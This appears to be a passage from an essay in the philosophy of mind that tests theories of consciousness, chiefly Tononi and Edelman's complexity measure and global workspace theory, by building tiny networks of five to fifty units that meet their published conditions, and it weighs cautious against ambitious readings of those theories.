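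The complexity of all nine neurons can be calculated by treating the clusters as independent, so that a group shares p bits with the rest for every cluster it divides. For example, 9 of the 36 possible pairs lie inside a single cluster and share p bits with the rest, while the other 27 span two clusters and share 2p, for an average of 1.75p.

| Size of group | Possible groups | Average information shared with the rest |
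|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | p |
| 2 | 36 | 1.75p |
| 3 | 84 | 2.25p |
| 4 | 126 | 2.5p |

The total is 7.5p bits, or 75 bits at p = 10. A group of k neurons can't share more than kp bits, so no network of nine such neurons could score above 10p. This small network therefore reaches at least three quarters of the maximum score.

The clusters barely interact, though, so on Tononi and Edelman's hypothesis the candidate for consciousness is a single cluster, and the other six neurons only stand in for the rest of the brain. The relevant figure is therefore the cluster's p bits, not the total for all nine neurons. That is the most that three units can score. The measure can't distinguish balance from uniformity in a system this small. Complete agreement is supposed to count against a system, but three neurons in complete agreement still get the maximum score, whereas nine would score 4p out of a possible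 10p.

The cluster index does not exclude small systems either. Tononi and colleagues designed it to find strongly interacting regions in brain scans, and they corrected it so that groups of different sizes could be compared. In one of their tests, they simulated a system of eleven elements, six of which were correlated. Those six had an index of 47, whereas a value near 1 means that no boundary separates a group from the rest of the system.

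A more obvious worry is speed. At p = 10 the last vote lasts about 0.2 milliseconds, and a neuron's electrical spike takes about one millisecond, so no real neurons could produce it. The claim that the scheme works for any p is true only of the formal model. But the votes don't have to halve in length. Ten votes of 20 milliseconds each would also take 200 milliseconds, and neurons are fast enough for that.

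The problem is that the construction puts its capacity inside single neurons. A neuron with p = 10 has 1,024 distinct states and can change one bit while holding the other nine steady. Building it from simple on-off units would take at least ten, or ninety for the whole network. Because each vote concerns only one bit, the units for one bit never affect the units for another, so a cluster would consist of ten separate trios that take turns. Once its units agree, each trio has two joint states, 2 bits of integration and 1 bit of complexity. The cluster's repertoire appears rich only because ten unrelated units are counted as one neuron.

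Herzog and colleagues could repair this by letting the result of each vote influence the next, so that the bits belong together. The network would then need ninety units or somewhat more, which is still tiny. They could also insist on real neurons, which are much more complex than switches. *Consciousness as an Emergent Phenomenon* points out that single cells contain extremely complex networks of interacting units. Ten bits per neuron may then be modest, but a network of nine neurons would no longer be a simple system.

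The network is therefore larger than described, but the conclusion mostly holds. A clearer example came later from integrated information theory, which Tononi developed after his work with Edelman. The network with a phi of about 391 has only four on-off units, which have no hidden internal complexity. Proponents of the theory accept that some very small systems are conscious. For anyone who doesn't, requiring a high complexity score doesn't rule out small networks as intended.

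Tononi and Edelman could object that they stated only necessary conditions. They wrote that a group of neurons contributes to experience "only if" it belongs to such a cluster, which doesn't imply that every such cluster is conscious. They also described the cluster that sustains human consciousness as large. Both points are correct, but the first leaves the theory without a sufficient condition, and the second makes it rely on size again to exclude small networks.

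### What the addition explains

Doerig and colleagues warn that if an added requirement does exclude every small network, it may explain consciousness better than the mechanism it was meant to rescue. They also ask how much of the variance recurrence accounts for if it is only necessary for consciousness.

How much recurrence explains depends on which systems one compares. Similarly, a switch accounts for all the variation between light and dark in a house where every lamp works, but for much less in a repair shop where half the lamps have no bulb. Recurrence might explain nearly everything about why a person sees a word on one trial and misses it on the next, but almost nothing about why people have experiences and calculators don't. A theorist could accept this, but would then need a second theory, based on the added ingredient, such as attention or size, to say which creatures are conscious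 at all.

Herzog and colleagues think that features like recurrence belong to a minimal sufficient condition for consciousness, one with no redundant parts. This could be tested in principle, though nobody knows how to do so in practice. If a theory adds complexity to recurrence, the test is whether a complex network without recurrence would be conscious. If it would, recurrence is redundant.

Some additions are still better than others. Requiring synchrony to be selective gives the right result for seizures, so it has a justification independent of the small network argument. By contrast, the only reason to require at least a million neurons is to exclude the small networks that cause trouble for the theory. That requirement would also rule out consciousness in honeybees, which have slightly fewer than a million neurons, without any evidence about bees.

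A size requirement can be principled when it follows from what the mechanism has to do. If a theory requires a system to recognise thousands of objects and remember where it met them, the system will need a great many units, even if the theory doesn't specify a number. Taylor's criterion suggests a requirement of this kind. When defenders of workspace theories propose thought or agency as extra conditions, the same test applies, namely whether the condition follows from what the mechanism has to do.

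There is often a good reason to require complexity for consciousness, but none for requiring a particular amount. *Consciousness*, which compares theories that place consciousness in the brain's matter with theories that place it in the brain's electromagnetic field, calls the complexity requirement sound because thoughts are rich in information and whatever produces them must be able to encode them. It adds that neither group of theories has an objective way to set the required level. Herzog and colleagues had already asked in 2007 which degree of complexity is sufficient, by which mathematical measure, and why.

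Researchers could base a threshold on evidence from patients, as Lamme did when he looked at how far information has to travel in the brains of people with minimal consciousness. But that threshold would separate one group of human patients from another, and applying it to a network of nine neurons assumes that the same level matters in every system.

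## A global workspace made of a few units

Global workspace theory is one of the leading functionalist theories of consciousness, but none of the networks in the 2007 article is a workspace. Herzog and colleagues mention the idea once, when they describe how O'Regan and Noë combined their sensorimotor theory with "a work space like model".

The seven-neuron network has some parts of a global workspace. Its neurons compete, one of them wins, and the winner sends signals back to the input neurons. In a workspace, though, the winner's signal also has to reach processes that took no part in the competition, such as those that control movement, and the network has no such processes. Other writers later described small networks that have them.

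### Two sketches

In 2020, Doerig and colleagues described the first global workspace made of a few units. In their summary of the simplest version of global workspace theory, peripheral neurons send signals to central ones, which bind the information together and broadcast it to the whole network. Two peripheral neurons connected to a small workspace with loops would meet that description, so Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory implies such a network is conscious. They don't specify how many neurons the workspace has or how to connect them.

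The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) gave more detail in *A Case for AI Consciousness*. They argue that, if global workspace theory is right, programs built around language models could easily become conscious. They describe a tiny workspace as an objection to their own argument, the small model objection. They cite the 2007 article for the general idea but devised the network themselves.

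The network has five neurons. Two are sensory neurons that respond to different inputs, and each counts as a perceptual module. These feed a workspace of two neurons, one that controls ignition and one that does the processing. The processing neuron sends its signal to the fifth neuron, an action module that moves a robotic limb, and back to the two sensory neurons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that this system might come close to meeting their conditions for consciousness, and that a few more neurons might be enough to meet them fully.

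The single processing neuron can't signal which stimulus won if it can only be on or off. Suppose one sensory neuron responds to a light on the left and the other to a light on the right. The processing neuron switches on no matter which light wins, so the limb gets the same signal either way and can't point at the light. Letting "off" stand for the right light doesn't help, because "off" already has to mean that nothing has won. The workspace therefore needs at least three states, one for each light and one for no winner.

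Removing the processing neuron wouldn't reveal the fault, because the limb would stop moving, which would suggest that the neuron had been working properly. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) makes a similar point about much larger artificial networks trained to use a workspace. The usual tests, such as disabling the workspace, show that a network depends on it but not what the workspace carries.

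A neuron with several firing rates would solve the problem by firing slowly for the left light and quickly for the right. But this gives a single neuron extra capacity, which was already a weakness of the nine-neuron network. Using two on-off units for the contents is fairer, and the total can stay at five if these units also take over ignition.

### A working version

Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, recommends building very small models to find out what a theory's terms imply, and asks what a global workspace would look like if someone built one. Five units are enough for a working example.

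Unit A responds to the left light and unit B to the right light. Two workspace units, WA and WB, are either on (1) or off (0). When WA is on, the left light is in the workspace, and when WB is on, the right light is. The motor unit M points the limb left when its value is 1 and right when it is −1. If sA and sB are the strengths of the two lights, the units follow these rules at every step:

- A = sA + 0.3·WA − 0.1·WB
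- B = sB + 0.3·WB − 0.1·WA
- WA is on if A − B + 0.8·WA − 0.8·WB is more than 0.5
- WB is on if B − A + 0.8·WB − 0.8·WA is more than 0.5
- M = WA − WB

A and B never fall below zero. In the first four rules, the W values on the right-hand side come from the previous step.

The terms with 0.3 and 0.1 are the signals the workspace sends back to the modules. They strengthen the module whose content is in the workspace and weaken the other. The terms with 0.8 let a workspace unit keep itself on and its rival off. The ignition threshold is 0.5.

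Both workspace rules depend on a single quantity, A − B + 0.8·WA − 0.8·WB, which we can call the balance. WA is on when the balance is above 0.5, and WB is on when it is below −0.5, so the two units can never be on together. Between those values the workspace is empty.

| Step | Left light | Right light | A | B | Balance | In the workspace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | nothing |
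| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | left light |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.1 | left light |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | left light |
| 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | nothing |
| 6 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | right light |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −1.1 | right light |

At step 1 the left light is too faint to enter the workspace, however long it shines, because the modules don't add up their input over time. At step 2 a strong left light competes with a faint right one, and the difference of 0.6 is enough to switch WA on. Both lights then go out, but WA stays on. It contributes 0.8 to the balance directly and another 0.3 through module A.

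At step 4 a right light of 0.6 appears. It would enter an empty workspace, since the balance would be −0.6. But with the left light's content already there, the balance stays at 0.6 and the right light is shut out. (A right light of 0.5 wouldn't demonstrate this blocking, because it couldn't enter even an empty workspace.) When the right light brightens to 0.9, the balance drops to 0.3. That is too low to keep WA on but not low enough to switch on WB, so the workspace is empty for one step. The right light enters at the next step. If it had gone off after one step at 0.9, it would have cleared the workspace without entering.

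The network therefore has something like a paradigm case, because whether the same light of 0.6 enters the workspace depends on what is already there. Even when the right light doesn't enter, it raises module B to 0.5, much as a masked word affects the brain without the person seeing it.

The unseen light can also affect behaviour if two extra connections let the modules influence the limb directly, adding a tenth of A − B to M. While the left light's content is in the workspace, M is 1.03 if the right side is dark and 0.98 if the right light shines at 0.6. The right light slightly weakens the response to the left light without ever reaching the workspace. This loosely resembles how hidden words slowed the students in the masking experiment.

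The broadcast also affects what enters the workspace. Without the return signals to A and B, the left light's content would still outlast the light, because WA's own 0.8 is above the threshold. But the right light of 0.6 would then bring the balance down to 0.2 and take over the workspace one step later.

A sixth unit could represent wakefulness. If the ignition threshold rose from 0.5 to 2 whenever this unit was off, no light in the table would enter the workspace, and the network would lose any content it was holding. The theory could then apply to the difference between waking and sleep as well as the difference between seeing and missing a light.

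### Comparison with a workspace theorist's own model

Workspace theorists have produced the same effects in larger simulations. In *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (2005), Dehaene and Changeux simulated 960 neurons in eight columns of 120. The columns were arranged in pairs on four levels, from the first stage of sensory processing to the higher areas of the cortex, and the two columns in each pair stood for two possible contents.

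A very brief stimulus sent a single wave of firing up through the levels that then died away. A stimulus longer than a critical duration (15 milliseconds at one intermediate setting of wakefulness) caused ignition, in which the higher levels sent signals back down that kept the lower levels firing, and the activity lasted 200 to 300 milliseconds. If one content had already ignited, a stimulus for the other produced only the first wave. Dehaene and Changeux suggest that this may explain inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in one thing fail to notice another in plain view.

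The five units reproduce the threshold, the activity that outlasts its cause and the blocking of a rival, but they are much cruder than Dehaene and Changeux's model in other ways. Ignition in the larger model ends because the neurons tire. When Dehaene and Changeux removed that feature, the activity continued more or less indefinitely, as it does in the five units. The larger model also has spontaneous activity, so an identical stimulus near the threshold caused ignition on some trials and not on others. The five units would need random fluctuations in the light signals to vary in this way. Dehaene and Changeux also found that ignition disappeared when they disabled the connections from higher levels to lower ones, whereas WA and WB can keep themselves on.

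The five-unit network is more complete than the larger model in one respect. Its limb receives the result, while the larger model has no separate modules to receive it. Dehaene and Changeux write that in a fuller model, ignition would spread to further areas and so broadcast the stimulus's identity to many processors.

Dehaene and Changeux didn't say that their 960 neurons were conscious, and Albantakis notes that Dehaene and colleagues had denied that a 1998 model fully described a conscious workspace. But they were interested in properties of the architecture that "might be independent of the actual number of neurons". If ignition and blocking do come from the architecture, it is not surprising that a very small network can have them.

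### Two lists of conditions

Judging whether the five units have a global workspace requires a definition of one. Albantakis points out that workspace theory has no agreed necessary and sufficient conditions, but researchers have published several lists, two of which are specific enough to apply to the network.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that, if workspace theory is true, a system is conscious just in case it meets four conditions:

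1. It contains a set of modules that process information in parallel.
2. The modules produce representations that compete to enter a workspace through an information bottleneck. The activity of the modules (bottom-up attention) and the state of the workspace (top-down attention) both influence the outcome.
3. The workspace maintains and manipulates these representations, including in ways that make them more coherent at one time and over time.
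4. The workspace broadcasts the results back to sufficiently many of the modules.

The other list comes from a report on how to assess AI systems, by Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*. It covers several theories and gives four indicators for workspace theory:

- GWT-1: several specialised systems, or modules, that can operate in parallel.
- GWT-2: a workspace with limited capacity, which creates a bottleneck and requires a mechanism of selective attention.
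- GWT-3: global broadcast, so that information in the workspace is available to all the modules.
- GWT-4: attention that depends on the system's state, which allows it to use the workspace to query modules in succession and so perform complex tasks.

Butlin and colleagues present these as indicators, meaning features that make a system a stronger candidate for consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini read them as a rival set of necessary and sufficient conditions and reject parts of them.

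Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose their own conditions partly by asking what a workspace is useful for and partly by imagining changes to a conscious person. They think that if someone's working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand, she would be conscious of far more, so a limited capacity can't be essential. They also think she would stay conscious if she gained a module that sent information to the workspace and received none back, so the broadcast needn't reach every module. Dropping these two requirements makes their list more permissive, but it doesn't help the five-unit network, because its workspace already has a limited capacity and broadcasts to every module.

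### How the five units score

The lists overlap, so the comparison is easier to follow one requirement at a time.

| Requirement | Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Butlin and colleagues | Five-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules working in parallel | required | required | met trivially |
| Competition through a bottleneck | required | required | met |
| Limited capacity | not required | required | met |
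| Workspace influences what enters | required | required | met |
| Broadcast | to enough modules | to all modules | met |
| Maintaining contents | required | not listed | met |
| Manipulating contents for coherence | required | not listed | not met |
| Querying modules in succession | not listed | required | not met |

The workspace is a bottleneck, though a small one. Butlin and colleagues explain that the workspace must have less capacity than the modules feeding into it have together. Even if each light could only be on or off, the lights would have four combinations, while the workspace has three states. The workspace also influences what enters it, since a right light of 0.6 gets into an empty workspace but not an occupied one.

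Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the same two requirements generously in their own example. They design a program with modules for perception, for beliefs, and for desires and plans. A scoring rule picks fifty items to send to the workspace, and they count this as competition through a bottleneck. The workspace sends its results back to the belief and desire modules but not to perception, and they count this as broadcast. A network whose workspace reaches all three of its other units meets the same standard.

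"Global" seems to mean that the information reaches the system's modules generally, and a broadcast to three units does that here. One could object that a broadcast to so few units isn't global in any interesting sense. But if "global" requires some minimum number of modules, the theory has a size requirement and would need a reason for the number.

The modules are the network's weakest feature. Module A adds three numbers. It fits the theory's wording because it specialises in the left light and works in parallel with module B, but a human module is something like the system for recognising faces or planning a reach. Such a module can use what it receives from the workspace, whereas module B can only become a little less active when the left light wins.

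Whether the network fails the coherence condition is debatable. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat binocular rivalry as an example of the workspace enforcing coherence. The five units do something similar, since the left and right contents can never be in the workspace together. They also keep the limb steady by ignoring weak rivals. But the condition requires the workspace to manipulate its contents, and this one only lets them in, holds them and drops them.

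Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are less certain about this part of their list than about the rest. They say they have weaker intuitions about whether a system would lose consciousness if its workspace could no longer make contents coherent, and they allow for reasonable disagreement. They also discuss VanRullen and Kanai's list of conditions, which doesn't require the workspace to process anything. If the condition required the workspace only to maintain its contents, the five units would meet all four conditions, though the modules would still be a formality.

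VanRullen and Kanai do impose a different requirement. The shared workspace must have learned, through training, to translate between the modules' internal codes. Nobody trained the five units, so the network would fail this requirement. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that a machine might assemble an exact copy of an adult from lifeless parts, and that the copy would be conscious although its brain had never been trained. Anyone who accepts this can't rule out the small network for its lack of training. In any case, training could presumably produce similar connection strengths in a network of five units.

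This workspace also holds very little information, at most about 1.6 bits, because it has only three possible states. Neither list sets a minimum for how much a workspace must hold. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think consciousness doesn't require rich perceptual detail, because a person who lost visual experience but kept vaguer feelings of knowing would still be conscious. But even a vague thought can be about almost anything, whereas this workspace can only represent a light on the left or a light on the right.

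### What the missing abilities would cost

Manipulating contents means doing something with them once they are in the workspace. In one example that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take from Baars, unconsciously seeing the word "dog" makes "puppy" easier to recognise a few seconds later, but there is no such effect for two-word compounds such as "potato soup". Baars suggests that the brain needs the workspace to combine the two meanings.

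A tiny network can also combine two contents. In the table, the right light's content replaces the left light's. A more coherent interpretation of that sequence might be that a single light has moved to the right. To represent this, the network needs a memory unit that switches on with WA and stays on until WB comes on, and a "moved right" unit that switches on if the memory unit is still active when WB comes on. It needs another pair for movement to the left. All four can be simple on-off units, and no more units are needed to connect the "moved" units to the modules.

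This would give the workspace a new content that neither module supplied and makes sense of two other contents over time. It's a fixed rule for one situation, far from the general ability to make sense of what one sees, but the condition doesn't require generality. So nine units seem to meet all four of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's conditions as written, even with trivial modules. They were about right that their five neurons would need only a few more.

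Querying the modules in succession takes more units. Suppose each side may have a faint light of 0.4 or no light, and the network must detect whether the two sides differ. Neither light can enter the workspace unaided. A query unit for the left side can add 0.3 to A and subtract 0.5 from B. If the left light is there, A then reaches 0.7 and its content enters the workspace. Otherwise, A reaches only 0.3 and nothing enters. A memory unit records the result.

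Two more query units then do the same for the right side, one after the other, because new content may need one step to clear the workspace and another to enter it. Each query unit switches on the next. Finally, two units compare the stored answer with the new one. That adds six units: three for the sequence, one for memory and two for the comparison.

This version queries its modules in a fixed order. GWT-4 ties querying to the system's state, which suggests that the result of one query should affect which query comes next. For example, the network could check the right side if the left was lit, and a third place if the left was dark. This would take four more units, one for a third module, one for that module in the workspace and two for queries.

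The network has nineteen units so far, with one in each of the three sensory modules. To make these modules less trivial, each could instead have three light sensors and a unit that responds only to a particular pattern across them, which brings the total to 28. Better modules could easily make the network larger, though a cleverer design could probably use fewer units.

A more serious doubt concerns the words "complex tasks", because checking whether two lamps are both lit isn't complex. Adding two eight-digit binary numbers is a better candidate. Two modules could each store one number in eight units. Eight units keep track of the position, and sixteen release the digits at that position to the workspace, where two units work out the sum and the carry. Another eight units store the result. The whole network has fifty units and can add any two numbers up to 255 by querying its modules eight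 times.

*Does the Workspace Do the Work?* cites a 2025 study in which Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen routed information through a workspace in an artificial network to chain one operation to the next. The fifty-unit adder also chains operations, but so does the calculator in Herzog and colleagues' article, which is presumably unconscious.

### How far "a handful" is true

Five units are enough for the structure that workspace theorists usually describe. They can compete, ignite, keep a content active after its cause has gone, block a rival and broadcast the winner to the rest of the network. Doerig and colleagues were right that a few units suffice, although their one-sentence sketch didn't show it.

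A literal handful of units can't meet either published list of conditions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's list takes about nine units, and meeting both lists with slightly better modules takes closer to thirty. If the network also has to do a task such as the addition, it might need eighty. These figures come from one way of building the networks and could easily be off by a factor of two. Still, they fall within the range of roughly ten to a hundred neurons that Taylor gave in summarising the 2007 criterion for a suspect model.

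The number of units would be much higher if workspace theorists required the range of things that people can do with a conscious content. Dehaene and colleagues, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote them, list evaluating an item, memorising it, using it to guide action and reporting it in words. Each of these could take a great many units, and reporting in words would take by far the most. It would be odd to require all of them, because infants can't report anything in words. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer the objection by suggesting that small models may lack something further, such as thought or agency. A theorist who gives either response has to decide how many abilities are enough, and neither list sets a minimum.

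Doerig and colleagues also point out that broadcasting isn't limited to small networks or to minds. The immune system and the vegetative nervous system, which regulates functions such as heartbeat and digestion, can be seen as having a workspace structure, and so can billions of subsystems within a single brain. The immune system is enormous and does complicated things, so requiring a minimum number of units would exclude the five-unit network but not the immune system. A workspace theorist would have to say what the immune system's broadcasts lack, perhaps competition between messages for entry to a single workspace. But the five-unit network has that competition, so this answer wouldn't exclude it.

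## Whether the theories claim to hold for every system

A small network counts against a theory only if the theory implies that anything meeting its condition is conscious. Suppose the woman who studied lamps in a house where every lamp worked had concluded only that, in that house, the switch determines whether a lamp is lit. She would be right, and a switch on a loose plank wouldn't prove her wrong. Some defenders of the theories answer the small network argument in the same way, saying that the theories were always about people.

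### Conscious states and conscious systems

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call this reply the within/between objection. Researchers have mainly used global workspace theory to tell conscious from unconscious information within one person, and the objection is that nobody has justified using it to tell conscious beings from unconscious ones. They discuss it as a threat to their own argument about AI, but it also defends a theory against the small network argument. SelfAwarePatterns' *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness* (2020), a blog post on the criteria that Doerig and colleagues proposed, uses it this way. The blogger takes several of the theories to explain why brain-like systems are conscious, and finds it "strawmannish" to judge them without that assumption.

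The objection separates two claims:

- In an awake human being, a state is conscious if and only if it has feature F.
- Any system whatever is conscious if and only if it has a state with feature F.

Masking experiments bear on whether a theory holds for awake humans, while the small networks bear only on whether it holds for every system. The first claim is easily mistaken for the second. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini look for the functional role, F, that makes a state conscious, then count a system as conscious when one of its states is, which is a harmless step. The disputed assumption is that F makes a state conscious wherever it occurs, rather than only in creatures that already meet the other requirements for consciousness.

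Many researchers say they are looking for the neural correlates of consciousness, which suggests they are making only the restricted claim. Michel and Lau (2020), in *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory*, explain that a correlate is the smallest set of neural events sufficient to make a mental state conscious rather than unconscious, all other things being equal. In an awake person, those other things include a working brainstem and much else. So a researcher who proposes recurrent processing as a correlate is making no claim about whether two neurons in a dish are conscious.

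### What the theorists wrote

Grossberg comes closest to an explicit disclaimer. In *Consciousness CLEARS the mind* (2007), published in the same special issue as the small network argument, he predicted that all conscious states in the brain are resonant states, in which neurons keep each other active. This makes resonance necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Herzog and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that Grossberg hadn't asserted the converse. Grossberg (2021) rejected it, heading part of a reply to Doerig and colleagues "All conscious states are resonant states, but not conversely".

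The seven neurons that settle on a tomato therefore don't refute his claim. But he concedes more than those who raise the within/between objection. If some resonant states in a human brain are unconscious, resonance alone can't explain the difference between a seen word and a missed one, and the theory needs a further condition for people as well as for small networks.

The other disclaimer concerns a simulation of the Stroop task in Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux's *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* (1998). In this task, a person sees a colour word printed in a different colour and has to name the ink, which takes effort because reading is the stronger habit. In the simulation, four units stood for the words, four for the inks and four for the answers, and the direct connections from words to answers were stronger than those from inks to answers. These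 connections were enough for reading the word, or for naming an ink when no word interfered. When the network had to name the ink of a conflicting word, it made a series of errors. The errors raised its vigilance, and for about thirty trials its workspace units tried out different patterns of activity, until one pattern amplified the ink and suppressed the word. With practice, the direct connections became enough for this task too, and the workspace units became inactive.

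Dehaene and colleagues wrote that this network "does not aim at an exhaustive description" of a conscious workspace, because it covers only what is typical of effortful tasks. Their list of things still to add included self-representations that might let the simulated organism reflect on its own processes.

That protects the simulation more than the theory. Admitting that a model leaves out part of a conscious workspace doesn't imply that a complete workspace could exist without consciousness, or that it would have to be in a human head. Changeux and Dehaene (2008) write that their models are minimal and so can't describe reality exhaustively, which is true of a simple model of anything. But a workspace theorist can point out that the five-unit workspace is far simpler than the Stroop network and must leave out at least as much. She would then need to say which of the missing parts matter.

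Workspace theorists have also written as if their theory were general. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) postulated that the global availability of information through the workspace is "what we subjectively experience as a conscious state". If being available in this way is the same thing as being conscious, then any system with this availability is conscious. But the availability they describe is demanding, since it includes evaluation and intentional action, and "we" may mean only human beings.

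In 2017, Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider asked whether machines could be conscious. According to Albantakis, they proposed a functional definition that could in principle extend to machines, but left open the question of phenomenal consciousness, which is experience itself. Philosophers distinguish it from access consciousness, which a state has when it is available for reasoning and for guiding speech and action. Few people would object to saying the five-unit network has a trace of access consciousness, because a light in its workspace steers its limb. The small network argument works only against a theory that implies the network is phenomenally conscious, so it doesn't apply to a definition that leaves experience aside.

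Lamme made the most general claim. He proposed defining consciousness as recurrent processing, which would apply to any system with the right kind of recurrence, just as the definition of a mammal applies to dolphins. Herzog and colleagues and Albantakis both cite his 2006 paper for the view that very simple systems are conscious to a minimal degree. Lamme, at least, can't easily object that his critics have extended a theory about people to all systems.

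### Cautious and ambitious readings

Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, asks whether workspace theory could settle which animals are conscious, and finds that the answer depends on how one reads the theory. On the cautious reading, entering the workspace makes a representation conscious in adult humans who can report their experiences. The theory then has no implications for animals, infants or patients in a minimally conscious state. Birch thinks this is the most natural reading. On the ambitious reading, entering a global workspace makes a representation conscious in general, and a broadcast mechanism in any system is evidence that the system is conscious.

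The five-unit network is a problem only for the ambitious reading, and Birch reaches a similar problem by starting from the human brain and removing parts. Suppose a person's workspace loses its connection to the system for verbal report, and then to the system for understanding other minds. It is unclear how many connections the workspace could lose and still make its contents conscious. If any broadcast network is enough, very simple robots are conscious, a conclusion Birch wants to avoid. But there is no reason to require every connection the human workspace has, either. To find out how many are needed, researchers would already have to know which animals and which brain-damaged people are conscious, and they had hoped to learn that from the theory.

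Birch calls the general difficulty the dilemma of demandingness. There is good evidence that a complete human workspace is sufficient for consciousness, because adults can report what they see, but no other animal has one. Less demanding conditions apply more widely but have weaker support. Björn Merker's theory, for example, locates consciousness in the midbrain, which all vertebrates have. Merker relied on children born with severe damage to the cortex, who seem to recognise their families but can't describe any experience. Critics reply that the children's remaining cortex could explain their behaviour. The conditions that five units can meet are weaker than any Birch considers. On the ambitious reading, the case that they are sufficient was already weak before anyone described a small network that met them.

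The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who defends workspace theory, argues in *The Negative Semantic Argument* that there is no boundary to discover. People know what consciousness is from their own case, he says, and that doesn't settle what to say about creatures whose states resemble theirs more or less closely. Any cutoff would have to be stipulated. He doesn't regard this as a defect in the theory, because on his version consciousness isn't an extra property on top of the broadcasting.

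If Carruthers is right, a full description of the five units leaves nothing more to find out about whether they are conscious. The argument then fails against the theory, but only because "this network is not conscious" is no longer a plain statement of fact. Albantakis holds instead that it either feels like something to be a system or it doesn't, however poor the system's experience might be. The small network argument depends on her view or something close to it.

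### Detecting consciousness and being identical with it

Michel and Lau draw a related distinction within integrated information theory. On the weak version, which they call Empirical, measures of integrated information can serve as evidence of whether someone is conscious, as in waking or dreaming, or unconscious, as in a coma, under anaesthesia or in dreamless sleep. On the strong version, which they call Fundamental, integrated information is consciousness, just as water is H₂O.

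They think the evidence gives some support to the weak version but not the strong one. People who are awake also think and remember more than people in a coma, so the measure may track cognition. Workspace theory could explain the same results if broadcasting works best in a complex network. Nobody can calculate the exact quantity for a real brain, and researchers' approximations don't always agree.

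A small network can't be a counterexample to a theory that offers only a marker of consciousness. A pulse is an excellent sign that an accident victim is alive, even though a pump can push water through a tube in regular beats. Michel and Lau work out their distinction only for integrated information theory, but they say their points aren't specific to it. Birch's cautious reading falls between their two versions, because it goes beyond detecting consciousness to say what makes a state conscious, but only in adult humans.

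| Type of claim | What it says about feature F | Would an unconscious small network with F refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | F is evidence that a person is conscious | No |
| Cautious | In adult humans, F makes a state conscious | No |
| Ambitious | F makes a state conscious in any system | Yes |
| Identity | Having F is being conscious | Yes |

Michel and Lau's own argument against the identity claim concerns necessity. Brains can often do the same job with slightly different sets of neurons, so it is unlikely that only one exact causal structure could produce a given experience. The small network argument instead concerns sufficiency, and proponents of the strong version accept that even a set of inactive logic gates could be conscious.

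### Mechanisms and functions

Fahrenfort and van Gaal (2021), in *Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power*, also think that the criteria of Doerig and colleagues misjudge the theories, but for a different reason. They hold that empirical theories of consciousness are mechanistic rather than functionalist. A mechanistic theory explains consciousness by the parts of a system and how they interact. Most of the criteria instead concern whether two systems are functionally equivalent. In their view, such criteria aren't neutral between theories and don't help choose between mechanistic ones.

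The complaint fits one of those criteria, the argument that any network with loops has a loopless equivalent that gives the same outputs, but it doesn't fit the two looped neurons well. Nobody thinks that two neurons do what a brain does, and Herzog and colleagues chose them because they contain the proposed mechanism, a loop.

The five-unit workspace is a harder case. Its units compete and broadcast by adding a few numbers, whereas Dehaene and colleagues described neurons with long-range axons, mostly from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, with strong connections to the thalamus. If those details are part of the theory, the five units don't have the mechanism. But neither does an octopus, which has no cortex, so insisting on the details restricts the theory to animals with brains like ours. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a similar functionalist position, neurofunctionalism, on which the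 relevant functions are so rich that only a human brain can perform them, and they count it as an exception to the small model objection.

### Parts of a sufficient condition

Herzog and colleagues disagree with the restricted theorist less than one might expect. In a footnote, they call features like recurrence parts of a minimal sufficient condition, one with no redundant parts, and they also write that "something has to be added".

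A switch, a bulb and current form a minimal sufficient condition for a lamp to light a room. With a green lampshade added, the set is still sufficient but no longer minimal, because the lamp would light without the shade. The switch belongs to a minimal sufficient condition but isn't necessary for light in the room, since a candle needs no switch. The footnote is therefore weaker than the main text, where Herzog and colleagues call the proposed features "trivially necessary". The footnote leaves open that some animal is conscious without recurrence.

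If B stands for everything else that consciousness requires in an awake person, the footnote amounts to the claim that F and B together are sufficient for consciousness, but F alone is not. A cautious theorist can agree, because she says only that F makes a state conscious in a being that has B. The remaining disagreement is whether she may leave B unspecified.

What the argument shows about a theory therefore depends on what the theorist claimed. If she claimed that F is sufficient in any system, one unconscious network with F refutes her claim. If she claimed that F makes the difference in awake people, the network doesn't refute her claim but shows that her account leaves out B. If, like Grossberg, she claimed only that F is necessary, no small network with F could refute her claim.

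In their other-systems argument, Doerig and colleagues object that this restriction limits a theory's usefulness. A cautious workspace theorist can't use her theory to decide whether a newborn, an unresponsive patient or a bee is conscious. She can't use it to deny that a machine is conscious either, because it has no implications for machines. And without an account of B, she can't say when a person with brain damage has fallen outside the theory's range.

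Albantakis thinks the conditions in a complete theory must be sufficient for consciousness in any system that meets them, however simple. She calls it unscientific to require a minimum size or a biological substrate just to avoid an uncomfortable result. That seems right for a complete theory, but a theory of how consciously seen words differ from unseen ones can be useful before anyone has a complete one.

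### The missing condition X

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that the small model objection and the within/between objection are both motivated by the idea that consciousness has a further necessary condition, which they call X. People who raise the first objection think small networks lack X, while those who raise the second think all humans have X and that it partly explains why the information in humans' workspaces is conscious. X is therefore B, or part of it.

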